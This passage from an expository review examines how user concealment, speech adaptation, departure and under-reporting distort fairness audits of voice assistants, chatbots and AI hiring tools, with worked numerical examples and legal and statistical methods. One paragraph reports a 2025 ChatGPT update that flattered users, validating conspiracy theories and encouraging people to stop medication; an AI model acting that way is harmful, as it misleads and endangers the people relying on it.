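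These findings do not show that applicants alter their names for a machine. The experiments on AI assessors measured how analytical participants claimed to be and did not test whether they hid their race, sex or age. The name changes in the previous section were aimed at human recruiters, customers and partners in a game. An applicant might expect a name to influence software less than it influences a recruiter, or might expect the software to have learned to treat names as recruiters do.

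### What people keep from chatbots

Users of text chatbots may withhold an identity because they expect worse answers or worry about where the information will go. Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *I had nobody to turn to*, found the second worry much more common. They surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about asking chatbots for advice on mental health, sexual health and relationships. Four respondents were hesitant to tell a chatbot about their LGBTQ+ identity, citing general privacy concerns or the fear that their data would reach the wrong people. One man, otherwise positive about chatbots, feared that they might be connected to a government trying to track transgender people, and he tried not to "leave a record".

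By contrast, only two respondents explicitly cited social bias in the model as a reason to avoid chatbots. Several others considered chatbots less biased than the people around them. A lesbian respondent in a rural, religious area said she would rather ask a chatbot than a neighbour about identifying as non-binary. Another respondent, who had not yet come out, had asked a chatbot how their sexual orientation might change after transitioning. People who conceal an identity from everyone they know may still tell a chatbot, so chat logs could contain identities that they would leave off a form.

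The two fears call for different remedies. Evidence that a chatbot treats everyone equally would do little to reassure someone who is afraid of a leak, but a promise to delete conversations might. Someone with that fear also has reason to avoid an auditor's demographic survey, since it creates another record. An auditor also cannot assume that privacy worries are spread evenly across groups. The man who feared government tracking worried about what his data would reveal about his gender, so the data he withholds would still be missing not at random.

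The studies described here do not estimate how many chatbot users withhold their race, religion, disability, sexuality or dialect, and an auditor should not use an estimate from speech recognition instead. Comments volunteered by four people cannot establish a rate. Hobbs and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a site where people complete paid surveys, and caution that their findings do not represent all LGBTQ+ people.

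The survey also found signs of lower use. It asked about 15 situations, such as coping with isolation at work or exploring a new kind of relationship, and LGBTQ+ respondents were on average 8.5 percentage points less likely than others to have used a chatbot in a given situation. The 95% interval ran from 18.6 points less likely to 0.5 points more likely, and the comparison group had only 13 people. Transgender respondents were less positive about chatbots than other LGBTQ+ respondents (33.3% against 72.5%). However, 20 of the 73 respondents came from a second round of recruitment open only to transgender people in the United States, and most of the rest lived elsewhere, so the difference could partly reflect country. Respondents also gave reasons for avoiding chatbots that were unrelated to discrimination, such as preferring human support or disliking AI in general.

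Survey questions can blur the fear of being profiled with the fear of being treated differently. A questionnaire in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026) asks whether people's willingness to use voice input would be affected if a chatbot inferred traits such as gender or age from their voice and adjusted its responses to match. Someone who would stop speaking to the chatbot might object to the inference, the different treatment, or both. An auditor would learn more from separate questions about each.

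Dialect is also hard to interpret in typed messages, because many people write differently from the way they speak. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) asked speakers of African American English to rate prepared chatbot conversations. They often rated chatbots that wrote in the dialect lower than those that wrote in standard English, but they rated spoken chatbots higher with an African American voice and some features of the dialect. The raters may have disliked clumsy imitations, and they were judging a chatbot's language instead of writing their own. Still, the result suggests that people can welcome a dialect in speech but not in text. If a log of typed questions contains no dialect, the users may be hiding it from the chatbot, or they may write that way to anyone.

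### What reaches the log

Whether an auditor can detect any of these changes depends on when the user makes them and on what the system stores.

| What the user does | What a log may contain | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rewords a request | Several attempts close together | Proof that they were the same request |
| Speaks louder, slower or more clearly | The change, if the system keeps audio | Any sign of it in a transcript |
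| Abandons a question | An error or irrelevant answer, then silence or a new topic | What the user wanted to know |
| Asks someone else to speak | A success in another person's voice | The fact that the usual user could not get the same result |
| Uses a different dialect from the start | An ordinary success | The dialect the user avoided |
| Tailors answers to an AI assessor | A complete set of answers | What the applicant would otherwise have said |
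| Leaves an identity unmentioned | An ordinary conversation | The identity, and any sign that the user held it back |
| Never starts | Nothing | The person |

Repetition is the easiest of these changes to find, but a transcript can obscure it. It contains the recogniser's output, so a badly misheard first attempt may look like a different request from the successful second one. Harrington and colleagues could match the two because they had recordings. An auditor also has to link attempts by the same person, and Apple's changing identifiers allow that only for a short time.

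A request made by someone else on the user's behalf is more misleading than a missing record. About a fifth of Liang and Wassink's respondents had another person operate the device when it failed them. If the system ties that request to the user's account, the auditor may record a success for someone the system could not understand.

A user's change in behaviour can also stop leaving evidence over time. Someone new to a voice assistant might try their home dialect, fail, and try again in a more standard one, which puts a failure in the log. After a few weeks, they may start with the standard one every time. If enough speakers learn this, the group's recorded failure rate will fall even though the recogniser is no better at understanding their dialect.

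## How each form of concealment changes the measured gap

An invented example shows how far adaptation can lower a group's recorded failure rate and how other kinds of concealment can raise it.

In this example, a voice assistant has 10,000 users in each of two groups, A and B, and each user makes one request. The assistant gets 5% of A's requests wrong. It gets 20% of B's requests wrong when people speak naturally and 8% when they adapt their speech. If nobody conceals anything, A has 500 errors and B has 2,000, so the natural-behaviour gap is 15 percentage points. For simplicity, only members of B conceal, the log records every error, and everyone in B starts with the same 20% chance of an error.

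### Adapting and keeping the label

Suppose 60% of B adapt, and the log still identifies them as B because they stated their group when they signed up. The 6,000 who adapt get 480 errors, and the other 4,000 get 800. That makes 1,280 errors in B's 10,000 requests, or 12.8%, and the recorded gap is 7.8 points.

That is also the experienced gap, because every label is correct and users actually got the outcomes measured. But it is only about half the natural-behaviour gap. Each further tenth of B that adapts lowers the gap by another 1.2 points, down to 3 points when everyone adapts. An auditor who measured the gap at launch, when nobody had adapted, and again a year later could credit the developer with an improvement that came entirely from users adapting.

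B's recorded rate is a mixture of the rates for open and concealed users. Let *q* be the share of B who conceal, *u* the error rate of those who don't, and *v* the error rate of those who do. Let *j* be the share of open users whom the auditor counts as members of B, and *k* the share of concealed users whom the auditor counts that way. Then

B's recorded rate = [(1 − *q*) *j* *u* + *q* *k* *v*] / [(1 − *q*) *j* + *q* *k*].

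The numerator adds up the errors and the denominator adds up the people. When the auditor counts everyone, *j* and *k* both equal 1, and the rate is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 8% = 12.8%. A better recogniser that got 12.8% of B's natural speech wrong would produce the same total in the log if nobody adapted. Analysts of police records face a similar mixture, because those records cover only the people officers stopped. If an auditor counts complaints instead of errors, silence also lowers *u* and *v*.

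### Withholding the label

If the same 6,000 people adapt but leave the group question blank, and the auditor drops every record without a label, the only members of B left are 4,000 who spoke naturally. B's recorded rate is then 20%, and the measured gap is 15 points.

This equals the natural-behaviour gap only because the example assumes that the 6,000 would have done as badly as the 4,000 if they had spoken naturally. In practice, people whose speech a recogniser often gets wrong have more reason to adapt. The people left in the audit would then be those whose speech it recognised more accurately, and the recorded gap would be smaller than the natural-behaviour gap. The 15-point figure is nearly double the 7.8-point gap that B's members experienced, because the auditor excluded the people who got better results.

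The auditor would know that 6,000 of the 20,000 records had no label, but not that they all belonged to B. Someone who read only the final figure would not know that any labels were missing. Tomar proposes nine items that an audit should disclose when its labels are incomplete, so that readers can interpret its rates.

### Passing as a member of the other group

If the 6,000 adapt and also claim to belong to A, the auditor finds 16,000 people labelled A. The model makes 980 errors on this group, 500 on A's real members and 480 on the people passing, an error rate of 6.1%. The rate for the 4,000 people still labelled B is 20%, so the recorded gap is 13.9 points.

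Passing raises B's rate from 12.8% to 20%, because B loses its better-served members, and raises A's by 1.1 points, because the people A gains do slightly worse than its own members. In the Georgian trust game, passing also made the recorded gap larger than the gap people experienced.

Random labeling mistakes blur two groups together and make any gap between them look smaller. Mislabeling people who pass need not have this effect, because they are not a random sample of B but, in this case, the members with the fewest errors.

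Auditors can introduce similar errors when they guess missing labels from a proxy, a recorded feature such as a surname. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) works out when such guesses bias an estimated disparity, and uses the result to explain why earlier assessments had overestimated disparities. *ℓBISG* (2026), a paper on predicting race from names, derives the error from assigning each person to the group their surname makes most likely. A larger log doesn't remove this error, because the estimate converges to the rate among people assigned to a group, which can differ from the rate among its actual members.

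### Leaving the system

Suppose that, in the earlier example where 6,000 people adapt and keep their label, half of the other 4,000 give up on the assistant before the audit begins. The 2,000 who stay and speak naturally have 400 errors, and the 6,000 who adapt still have 480. B then has 880 errors among 8,000 people, or 11%. The gap is now 6 points, which is 1.8 points smaller than before, although nobody who stayed is better off.

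The experienced gap now depends on how the auditor treats the people who left. If each of them counts as a failed request, B has 2,880 failures among 10,000 people, and the gap is 23.8 points. That may overstate the harm, since someone who types a message instead of dictating it might lose only a few seconds. Leaving them out is harder to defend, because the system would then appear to improve by driving away its worst-served users. An auditor could report both figures, but would first need to learn that 2,000 people had left and how many members of A had left too.

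### Hiding only the label

In the last version of the example, everyone in B speaks naturally, but the assistant gets 28% of requests wrong for 6,000 of them and 8% for the other 4,000. The 6,000 leave the group question blank because experience has taught them to expect bad treatment. The assistant makes 2,000 errors in total for B, so B's real error rate is 20%, and both the experienced gap and the natural-behaviour gap are 15 points. Because the auditor drops blank answers, they see only the 8% error rate and record a gap of 3 points.

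A standard confidence interval doesn't account for people choosing to hide their group. The 95% interval around the recorded gap would run from about 2 to 4 points, which reflects only chance variation. If the 6,000 had claimed to belong to A instead of leaving a blank, the recorded error rates would be 13.6% for A and 8% for B, and the auditor would conclude that the assistant served A worse.

The unlabelled records in this log have an error rate of 28%, far above the rate for either labelled group. The high rate does not show whose records they are, but it gives the auditor a good reason not to discard them.

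### What decides the direction of the error

When people hide their behaviour, the system handles their requests differently, so the experienced gap differs from the natural-behaviour gap. Hiding only a label does not change their outcomes, but it makes the recorded gap differ from the experienced gap. Changing the name on a CV can have both effects.

| What members of B do | Recorded gap | Experienced gap | Natural-behaviour gap |
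|---|---|---|---|
| 60% adapt and keep their label | 7.8 | 7.8 | 15 |
| 60% adapt and withhold their label | 15 | 7.8 | 15 |
| 60% adapt and pass as A | 13.9 | 7.8 | 15 |
| 60% adapt, and half of the rest leave | 6 | 6 if leavers don't count, 23.8 if they count as failures | 15 |
| The worst-treated 60% withhold their label and change nothing else | 3 | 15 | 15 |

When the auditor drops concealed users, the recorded gap differs from the experienced gap by *q*(*u* − *v*). The sign depends on whether the people who hide get better or worse results than the people who don't. If they hide and adapt, they do better, and dropping them overstates the gap by 0.6 × (20 − 8) = 7.2 points. If they hide because the system has treated them badly, dropping them understates the gap by 0.6 × (28 − 8) = 12 points. An auditor who knows only that many members of B withheld their label can't tell whether the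 recorded gap is too large or too small.

When concealed users pass as A, B's rate changes by the same amount, but they also affect A's rate. Here they raise it by 1.1 points, so passing exaggerates the experienced gap by 6.1 points instead of 7.2.

The audit would understate the gap even if both groups concealed at the same rate, because the recorded gap depends on people's reasons for concealing their group as well as how many do. Suppose 60% of A had also left the group question blank, for reasons unrelated to how the assistant treated them. A's recorded rate would still be 5%, B's would still be 8%, and the recorded gap would still be 3 points instead of 15.

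### The cost behind a successful request

The experienced gap reflects a real reduction in errors. The 6,000 speakers had 480 errors after adapting their speech, but would have had 1,200 if they had spoken naturally. An auditor who reported only the 15-point gap would be counting 720 failures that never happened.

But the experienced gap leaves out the unseen effort behind those results. One of Liang and Wassink's Gulf Coast respondents spoke to a voice system slowly and deliberately, as if to a foreigner. "It worked, but it felt awkward", the respondent said. Of the 215 people surveyed, 36.7% said voice technology required physical effort and 27.4% said it made them self-conscious about their speech. An Atlanta respondent reported feeling "inadequate speaking my own first language", a harm that may outlast the request. Liang and Wassink also cite research suggesting that switching between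 two dialects takes mental effort, which people who speak only one dialect never have to make.

### Judging the model

The natural-behaviour gap suits a developer judging a recogniser because it is the only one of the three gaps that stays the same when the users change but the system doesn't. With the same recogniser, the experienced gap would be 7.8 points at a company where 60% of B adapted and 12.6 points at one where 20% did. Résumé whitening can similarly make identical employers look different.

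Natural speech is hard to define because many people speak one way at home and another way to any stranger, human or machine. Suppose half of the 6,000 who adapted would have used the same speech with a bank clerk. If the auditor counts that as their natural speech, 3,000 members of B have a natural error rate of 8% and 7,000 have 20%, and the natural-behaviour gap is 11.4 points instead of 15. Both answers are defensible, since a developer choosing training data might want to include the home dialect, while someone testing a banking line might reasonably use the speech people use with a bank.

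Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, objected that paired tests of employers measure discrimination at the average firm, while discrimination in the market depends on the marginal firm, roughly the one that hires the last members of a group to find work. If workers can avoid the most biased employers, a test that includes those employers measures treatment that few workers meet. Similarly, if users have learned to avoid a speech recogniser's failures, a test with natural speech measures failures that few users meet.

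### Judging legal impact

Under the American employment law doctrine of disparate impact, a rule that applies to everyone can be unlawful if it harms a protected group much more than others. The doctrine comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employers, so it could apply to an automated job interview but not to a home voice assistant.

In *Garcia v. Spun Steak Company* (1993), the Ninth Circuit considered whether people's ability to adapt to a rule removes the harm. Spun Steak, a meat and poultry producer, had 33 workers, 24 of whom spoke Spanish. In 1990 it told its workers to speak only English in connection with work, and two bilingual workers and their union sued. The court held that the rule had no significant impact on bilingual workers because they could "readily comply", and that Title VII does not protect people from mere inconvenience. The workers argued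 that switching languages is not fully voluntary, but the court thought this irrelevant even if true. The court reasoned differently about workers who could not speak English, and sent one such worker's case back for a closer look at whether the rule had harmed her.

A court that reasoned this way about an automated interview would look at the experienced gap. It would judge the 6,000 people who adapted by their 8% error rate and take more interest in the other 4,000, particularly any who could not adapt. An auditor preparing evidence for such a case should therefore report the two groups separately, because the 12.8% average combines people whose claims would have very different chances of success.

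Judge Reinhardt, dissenting when the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case, wrote that the ability to comply is "by no means the measure" of harm. A rule that makes some passengers sit at the back of a bus is easy to obey. The comparison works best against the idea that easy compliance always makes a burden trivial. It helps less in judging how serious a particular burden is, since a recogniser's errors don't carry the deliberate insult of a segregated bus. The majority and the dissent disagreed about what counts as an adverse effect, and more accurate error rates would not have settled that.

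Exit more clearly deserves legal attention. Alabama once required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. Together, the limits excluded 41.13% of American women and less than 1% of men. The state rejected Dianne Rawlinson for her weight and, when she sued, objected that she had offered no figures on actual applicants. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court majority accepted national figures instead, partly because people who know they will fail may never apply. By the same reasoning, an auditor shouldn't assume that the 8,000 members of B who remain represent all 10,000.

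Alabama had published its limits, so anyone could apply them to national statistics. But few people can tell in advance whether a recogniser will recognise their speech, and no table lists how many people it would exclude, so an auditor would have to test it on samples of B's natural speech. The natural-behaviour gap can therefore be evidence about people who left or never applied, even where the legal question is what happened to them.

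These precedents may soon matter less to federal enforcement. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes a June Justice Department opinion that would limit disparate-impact liability to practices showing a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its hiring guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The Education Department dropped its own disparate-impact rule for schools in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). If courts adopt the Justice Department's view, a gap of any size will be weaker evidence by itself.

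### Counting the total burden

To know how much worse off a system leaves group B, we need to count both the errors people experienced and the burden they took on to avoid others. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) gives a formal measure of that burden. In its model, an institution publishes a rule for accepting people, such as a minimum credit score, and people can change their features at a cost. A group's social burden is the minimum cost of being accepted, averaged over its qualified members. The social gap is the difference between two groups' burdens.

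Two groups can bear unequal burdens even if their qualified members have the same features. If every change is *κ* times as burdensome for B's members as for A's, the social gap is (*κ* − 1) times A's burden. When *κ* is 2, B's extra burden equals A's entire burden. An audit of acceptances could miss this gap completely, because every qualified person in both groups might make the necessary changes and be accepted.

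Equally qualified people from different groups can also start with different scores. Milli and colleagues imagine an employer that treats grammatical errors as a sign of carelessness. Careful applicants who are not native speakers also make such errors, so they must do more than equally careful native speakers to look qualified. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so they would have to do more to reach any given cutoff. Under the model's assumptions, an institution that raises its cutoff to guard against gaming widens the social gap. A company could do the same if it treats a changed name or a practised accent as gaming and raises its cutoff in response.

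*Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) shows that a classifier can meet a fairness constraint on its results almost exactly and still leave a large gap in social burden between groups. In its simulations, that gap could grow much larger as people's scores became more spread out.

Social burden probably understates the effort users of a voice assistant make. It counts only the easiest change that works, as if users knew the rule in advance. If someone repeats a command, then shouts it, then succeeds with another accent, the measure leaves out the effort of the first two attempts.

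In the invented example, let *c* be the burden of adapting one request, as a fraction of the burden of one error. If 60% of B adapt and nobody in A needs to, the total burden gap is roughly 7.8 + 60*c* points. With *c* at 0.05, so that adapting twenty times is as bad as one error, the gap is 10.8 points. Adapting adds 3 points, even though each instance is a small burden, because people bear it on every adapted request, including the ones that would have worked anyway.

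Nobody has measured *c* for a real assistant, but researchers could start by asking what people would pay to get rid of the problem. In Liang and Wassink's survey, 63.3% of the 207 people who answered said they would pay for a service that recognised their dialect better. About a quarter preferred a single payment, and the rest of those willing chose a monthly fee. These answers cover errors and adaptation together, so an auditor would need to ask separately what people would pay to avoid adapting.

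A single request may also be the wrong unit to audit. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) points out that audits usually examine one episode, such as one job search or one credit application, and so miss harm that accumulates. It quotes Small and Pager on the "slow, lifelong buildup" of discrimination's "everyday sting". For voice assistant users, the burden of switching speech could shrink each year with practice, or grow if they conclude that their own speech is defective.

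### Whether adapting reduces the harm

A defender of the assistant could argue that successful adaptation truly reduces harm, and that the auditor should report only the 7.8 points. People adjust to tools all the time, and they care more about getting a message through than about a principle concerning dialects.

Much of this is right. Adapting cuts a user's chance of an error by 12 points, so it is worthwhile whenever *c* is below 0.12. If people adapt only when it is worthwhile, the burden gap must lie between 7.8 and 15 points, and B is better off than if nobody had adapted. Counting the harm as the full 15 points ignores the benefit users gain by choosing to adapt.

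The reply fails as a defence of the recogniser, which still gets 20% of B's natural speech wrong and works better for B's members only when they adapt their speech. It also doesn't apply to people who can't adapt, and it assumes that those who do have judged the system correctly, when people in several experiments expected more bias than they faced. Suppose the developer fixes most of the problem, so that B's error rate is 8% however its members speak, but 60% of them keep adapting out of habit. The recorded, experienced and natural-behaviour gaps would all be 3 points. With *c* at 0.05, the burden gap would be 6 points, half of it from effort that no longer reduced errors.

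## How complaints, ratings and departures mislead an auditor

An auditor who can't measure errors directly may turn to the feedback an operator keeps. This includes ratings and complaints, which users give deliberately, and retries (repeated requests) and retention (the share of users who come back), which are by-products of use. All four depend on what people do after a failure, and a group whose members blame themselves, adapt or leave may supply less of this feedback.

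In the earlier example of the invented voice assistant, if each group makes 10,000 requests and nobody adapts, A gets 500 errors and B gets 2,000. Suppose users in both groups give a thumbs-up to 5% of successes. A's users give a thumbs-down to 20% of failures, but B's users to only 5%, because more of them think the failure was their own fault. Each group then gives 100 thumbs-down. These make up 17.4% of A's ratings and 20% of B's, a gap of 2.6 percentage points, although the error rates differ by 15 points.

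### Fraud victims who don't complain

An auditor can't tell from complaint records alone whether a group that rarely complains is satisfied or just doesn't report its problems. To address this, Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, used nine consumer protection cases in which the companies' own customer records identified the victims. Raval, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, compared the victims' zip codes with those of people who had complained about the same companies. The complaints came from Consumer Sentinel, a database that pools reports to government agencies and private bodies such as the Better Business Bureaus.

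After adjustment for income, age, education and other features of each area, the complaint rate relative to the victim rate was an estimated 61% lower in an all-Black area than in one with no Black residents. The equivalent gap for Hispanic residents was 43%. On the first estimate, the all-Black area would need about 2.6 times as many victims per head to produce the same number of complaints per head.

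The pattern varied between cases, and the effect of the Black share of a zip code's population was statistically significant in six of the nine. In a case about payday loan applications, majority-Black zip codes had 185% more victims per head than the national average but only 42% more complaints. In a case about money transfers to impostors, they had 120% more victims and 145% more complaints. Because the data describe areas, they can't establish the race of anyone who complained or stayed silent.

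Raval doubts that victims in minority areas stayed silent because they didn't know where to complain, since the difference did not shrink when people lost thousands of dollars and had good reason to find out. Distrust of government also fits poorly, because complaints to the private Better Business Bureaus followed a similar pattern. Raval favours a more general lack of social trust, or a feeling of exclusion from society, but reached that explanation mostly by eliminating others.

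Raval also used the estimates to reweight complaints made across the country in 2015. People in heavily Black areas complained only slightly more often than people in areas with few Black residents, but their estimated rate of victimisation was more than three times as high. An analyst who treated the raw complaint rates as rates of harm would have missed most of that difference.

Missing ratings can be informative if the operator knows how many people could have left one. Raval cites work by Nosko and Tadelis on eBay, where unhappy buyers typically post no review, so the share of a seller's purchases that get any review helps indicate the seller's quality. An operator could similarly record how many people in each group saw a rating button and how many used it. A low response rate in one group would give an auditor a reason to investigate, though some people ignore rating buttons whatever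 their experience.

### When departures shape the next model

People who leave take their future data with them. If the developer retrains the model on data from current users, the next version may serve their group worse, and more of them may leave. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, described this loop with an equation for the expected number of users in each group:

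*N*(*t* + 1) = *N*(*t*) × *ν*(*R*(*t*)) + *b*.

Here *N*(*t*) is the number of users in the group in round *t*, *R*(*t*) is the average loss they experience, such as their error rate, and *b* is the number of newcomers each round. The function *ν* gives the share of existing users who stay, which falls as the loss rises. After each round, the developer trains a new model to minimise the average loss over all the data, so a group that has shrunk counts for less.

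Suppose each user's chance of leaving equals their group's error rate *R*, so the share who stay each round is *ν*(*R*) = 1 − *R*. If *b* newcomers join each round and the error rate stays constant, the group settles at *b*/*R* users, because departures then equal arrivals. With 1,000 newcomers a round in each group, a group with a 5% error rate settles at 20,000 users and a group with a 20% error rate at 5,000. If every user makes one request a round, each group then has 1,000 errors a round. An auditor who counted errors without counting users would find no difference between the groups.

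Retraining makes this worse in a two-cluster example that Hashimoto and colleagues simulated. Each group is a cluster of points, and the model must separate two classes with one straight line. One line works well for both clusters, but the best line for either cluster alone gets only half of the other's points right. Both groups begin with 1,000 users, gain 1,000 newcomers a round, and follow the rule *ν*(*R*) = 1 − *R*.

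The developer starts with equal numbers from both groups and never favours either, and the first model is accurate for both. Chance then leaves one group with slightly fewer users, so the next model fits the other group a little better. More of the smaller group leave, and the model after that fits the larger group better still. After about 500 rounds, almost none of the data come from the smaller group.

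Hashimoto and colleagues reduced the problem with distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the model with extra weight on the examples with the highest losses. It doesn't require group labels, which is useful where people withhold them. In the two-cluster simulation, it kept accuracy at about 80%. However, the method can't distinguish a badly served minority from noise or sabotage, since all three produce high losses. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions.

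They also tried the robust method on an autocomplete system, with 1,000 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. Each worker retyped tweets associated with either African American English or standard American English, then rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. Because a full online experiment would have cost too much, the researchers put those answers into the retention equation and simulated the later rounds. For the African American English tweets, the robust method raised estimated retention from 0.7 to 0.85. The study assigned each worker a dialect, so we can't use their answers to estimate how many speakers of that dialect would leave a real product.

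### Fairness rules that fail to keep people

Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) showed in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* that imposing a common fairness rule on every new model can fail to stop the loop. They modelled a system that accepts or rejects people from two groups according to a score and retrains after each round. One rule used the same cut-off for both groups, another accepted an equal share of each, and a third gave both the same false positive rate, which is the share of unqualified people wrongly accepted.

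Under the stated conditions, all three fairness rules allowed one group to shrink relative to the other, and once its share began to fall, it kept falling. The rules did not equalise what made people leave. If errors drive people away, two groups with equal acceptance rates can still leave at different rates because the system makes more mistakes about one of them. A model could satisfy the same rule every round while a group gradually disappeared from its data.

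Equalising the error rates worked when errors drove departures, because both groups then left at the same rate. It may not work when people leave for another reason, such as repeated rejection by a hiring system. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing the rule to match the cause of departure, so a developer has to know that cause. They tested the idea on synthetic data and on a standard dataset of American incomes, but they had to simulate departures in the income data because it contained none.

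Neither paper documents the whole loop in a deployed system. In the later survey of voice users, about half said they stopped using technology that failed them, but this is relevant only to the loop's first step. A field test would need retention figures for each group across several versions of one model and a record of the data used to train each version. The loop weakens if the developer buys speech samples from people who have left, or if users stay despite the errors because they have no alternative.

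Adaptation can also keep retention high while a group's representation in the training data falls. If B's speakers stay by imitating A's speech, the operator records good retention in both groups, but the data contain less and less of B's natural speech. The next model could then handle that speech worse, even if no users leave.

### Pooling reports from the public

One response to patchy feedback is to invite reports openly. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026), Dai, Raji and colleagues propose that people who use a system or are affected by it report bad experiences to an administrator, who pools the reports over time and acts if they reveal a pattern. The researchers knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI systems.

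Informal reports have sometimes been enough to get a faulty update withdrawn. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT so agreeable that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking medication. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues suggest that the posts succeeded partly because the problem affected all kinds of users and produced shareable examples. A failure that affects one small group may have neither advantage.

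Auditors still have to interpret the reports that a formal scheme collects. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for finding groups that a system harms disproportionately. The test compares a group's share of reports with its share of the people who could have reported. Auditors therefore need to know who uses the system, though not who was harmed.

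The key quantity is the report-to-incidence ratio, the number of reports for each person harmed. If *R* means that someone reports a harm and *Y* means that they experience it, the ratio for the whole population is *ρ* = P(*R*)/P(*Y*). For a group *G*, it is *ρ*(*G*) = P(*R* | *G*)/P(*Y* | *G*). The ratio counts mistaken reports as well as accurate ones.

A group's relative risk is its rate of harm divided by the average rate. From these definitions,

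share of reports / share of population = relative risk × *ρ*(*G*)/*ρ*.

A group can therefore be over-represented in the reports because the system harms it more, because it reports more readily, or both. To separate the two, an auditor has to assume that no group's report-to-incidence ratio is more than *b* times the average. If the group's share of reports is at least *β* times its share of the population, its relative risk must then be at least *β*/*b*.

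For example, Dai and colleagues suppose that no group's ratio is more than 25% above average, so *b* = 1.25. If a group files at least 1.75 times its expected share of reports, its relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4. The system then harms its members at least 40% more often than average, even if they report as readily as the assumption allows.

### The group that reports half as often

The same equation shows how a badly harmed group can escape notice. If a system harms one group twice as often as average, but the group's report-to-incidence ratio is half the average, the two factors multiply to 1 and the group files reports at the average rate.

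| | Everyone | The group | The group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| People harmed | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Reports | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The group suffers a fifth of the harm but sends only a tenth of the reports, which is exactly its share of the population. A correctly working test that compares share of reports with share of population should not flag the group, however many reports come in.

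A flag can be informative if the auditor has good grounds for *b*, but the absence of a flag is not, because *b* limits how much a group might over-report but not how much it might under-report. To rule out serious harm, the auditor would also need to assume a lowest plausible reporting rate. In this example, an auditor who assumes that the group reports at least half as readily as average could conclude only that its relative risk is no more than 2.

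The numbers are invented, but Raval's fraud cases suggest they are realistic. In those cases, the report-to-incidence ratio falls by 61% between areas, a larger difference than the one in the table. Adding a report button would not remove this difference if victims stayed silent because they expected nobody to help.

### Vaccine and mortgage tests

The test worked well when Dai and colleagues applied it retrospectively to a known medical harm, myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination. They compared reports from VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine side effects, with vaccination figures for 29 groups defined by age and sex.

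With *β* set at 2, three versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34, 61 and 69 reports, all by the end of March 2021. The test flagged boys aged 12 to 17 in May, the month regulators authorised the vaccine for ages 12 to 15. The researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, which made the task easier. VAERS also receives mandatory reports from health professionals and manufacturers, so it can record a patient's harm even if the patient doesn't report it. Chatbot users usually have no equivalent professional to report bad answers for them.

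For mortgages, Dai and colleagues had no comparable reports, so they simulated them from 2019 records of 183,000 applicants to three large US lenders. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to their income. The test searched 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. In one simulation every refused applicant reported, in another those with healthier finances were more likely to report, and in a third they were less likely to.

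With *β* at 1.4, the version of the test that best balanced speed and accuracy needed an average of 718 to 1,542 reports, depending on who reported. The first group it flagged had a true relative risk of about 1.7 in each simulation. With *β* at 1.6 and healthier applicants reporting less, a faster version stopped after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged first had an average relative risk of only 1.05. One group's report-to-incidence ratio in that simulation was 2.7 times the average, so the formula guarantees only a relative risk of at least 1.6/2.7, or about 0.6, which is no evidence of extra harm.

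The mortgage simulations show that the test can tolerate some misleading reports, but they did not include a group that stayed silent because it expected discrimination. An applicant's chance of reporting depended on their finances, not directly on their race, sex or age.

### Estimating silence from duplicate reports

Cities face a similar problem with fallen trees and potholes, since an area with few reports may have few hazards or few people who report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) separates these explanations by using several people's reports of the same incident. The first report establishes that the incident exists, so later reports show how readily people report it.

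In the simplest version, reports of an incident arrive independently at a constant average rate. The researchers start counting after the first report and stop when the city inspects or repairs the problem, or after a fixed period. The estimated rate is the number of further reports divided by the total time they watched. If ten incidents receive ten further reports over a combined 200 days of observation, the rate is 0.05 a day, and the average wait for a first report is 20 days.

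The rate also indicates how many incidents nobody reports. At 0.05 reports a day, the chance that a hazard lasting 30 days draws no report is e^(−1.5), or about 22%. In an area where people report at half that rate, it is about 47%. An official who counted only reported hazards would underestimate the second area's problems by much more.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees in New York and more than 900,000 requests to two Chicago departments. For a typical hazardous tree in poor condition, they estimated an average reporting delay of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. After accounting for incident type and severity, they found that New York neighbourhoods with higher incomes and larger white populations reported faster, while those with larger Black populations reported more slowly. Chicago neighbourhoods with a larger share of Black residents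 also tended to report more slowly, but some other demographic patterns differed from New York's.

The method suits a tree that many strangers walk past, but not most chatbot failures, because usually only one person sees the answer. If that person retries five times or sends three complaints, those are not independent reports. For this reason, the researchers used anonymised caller details to remove repeat reports by the same person from the New York data. They also caution that the method does not easily handle private problems such as bed bugs in an apartment.

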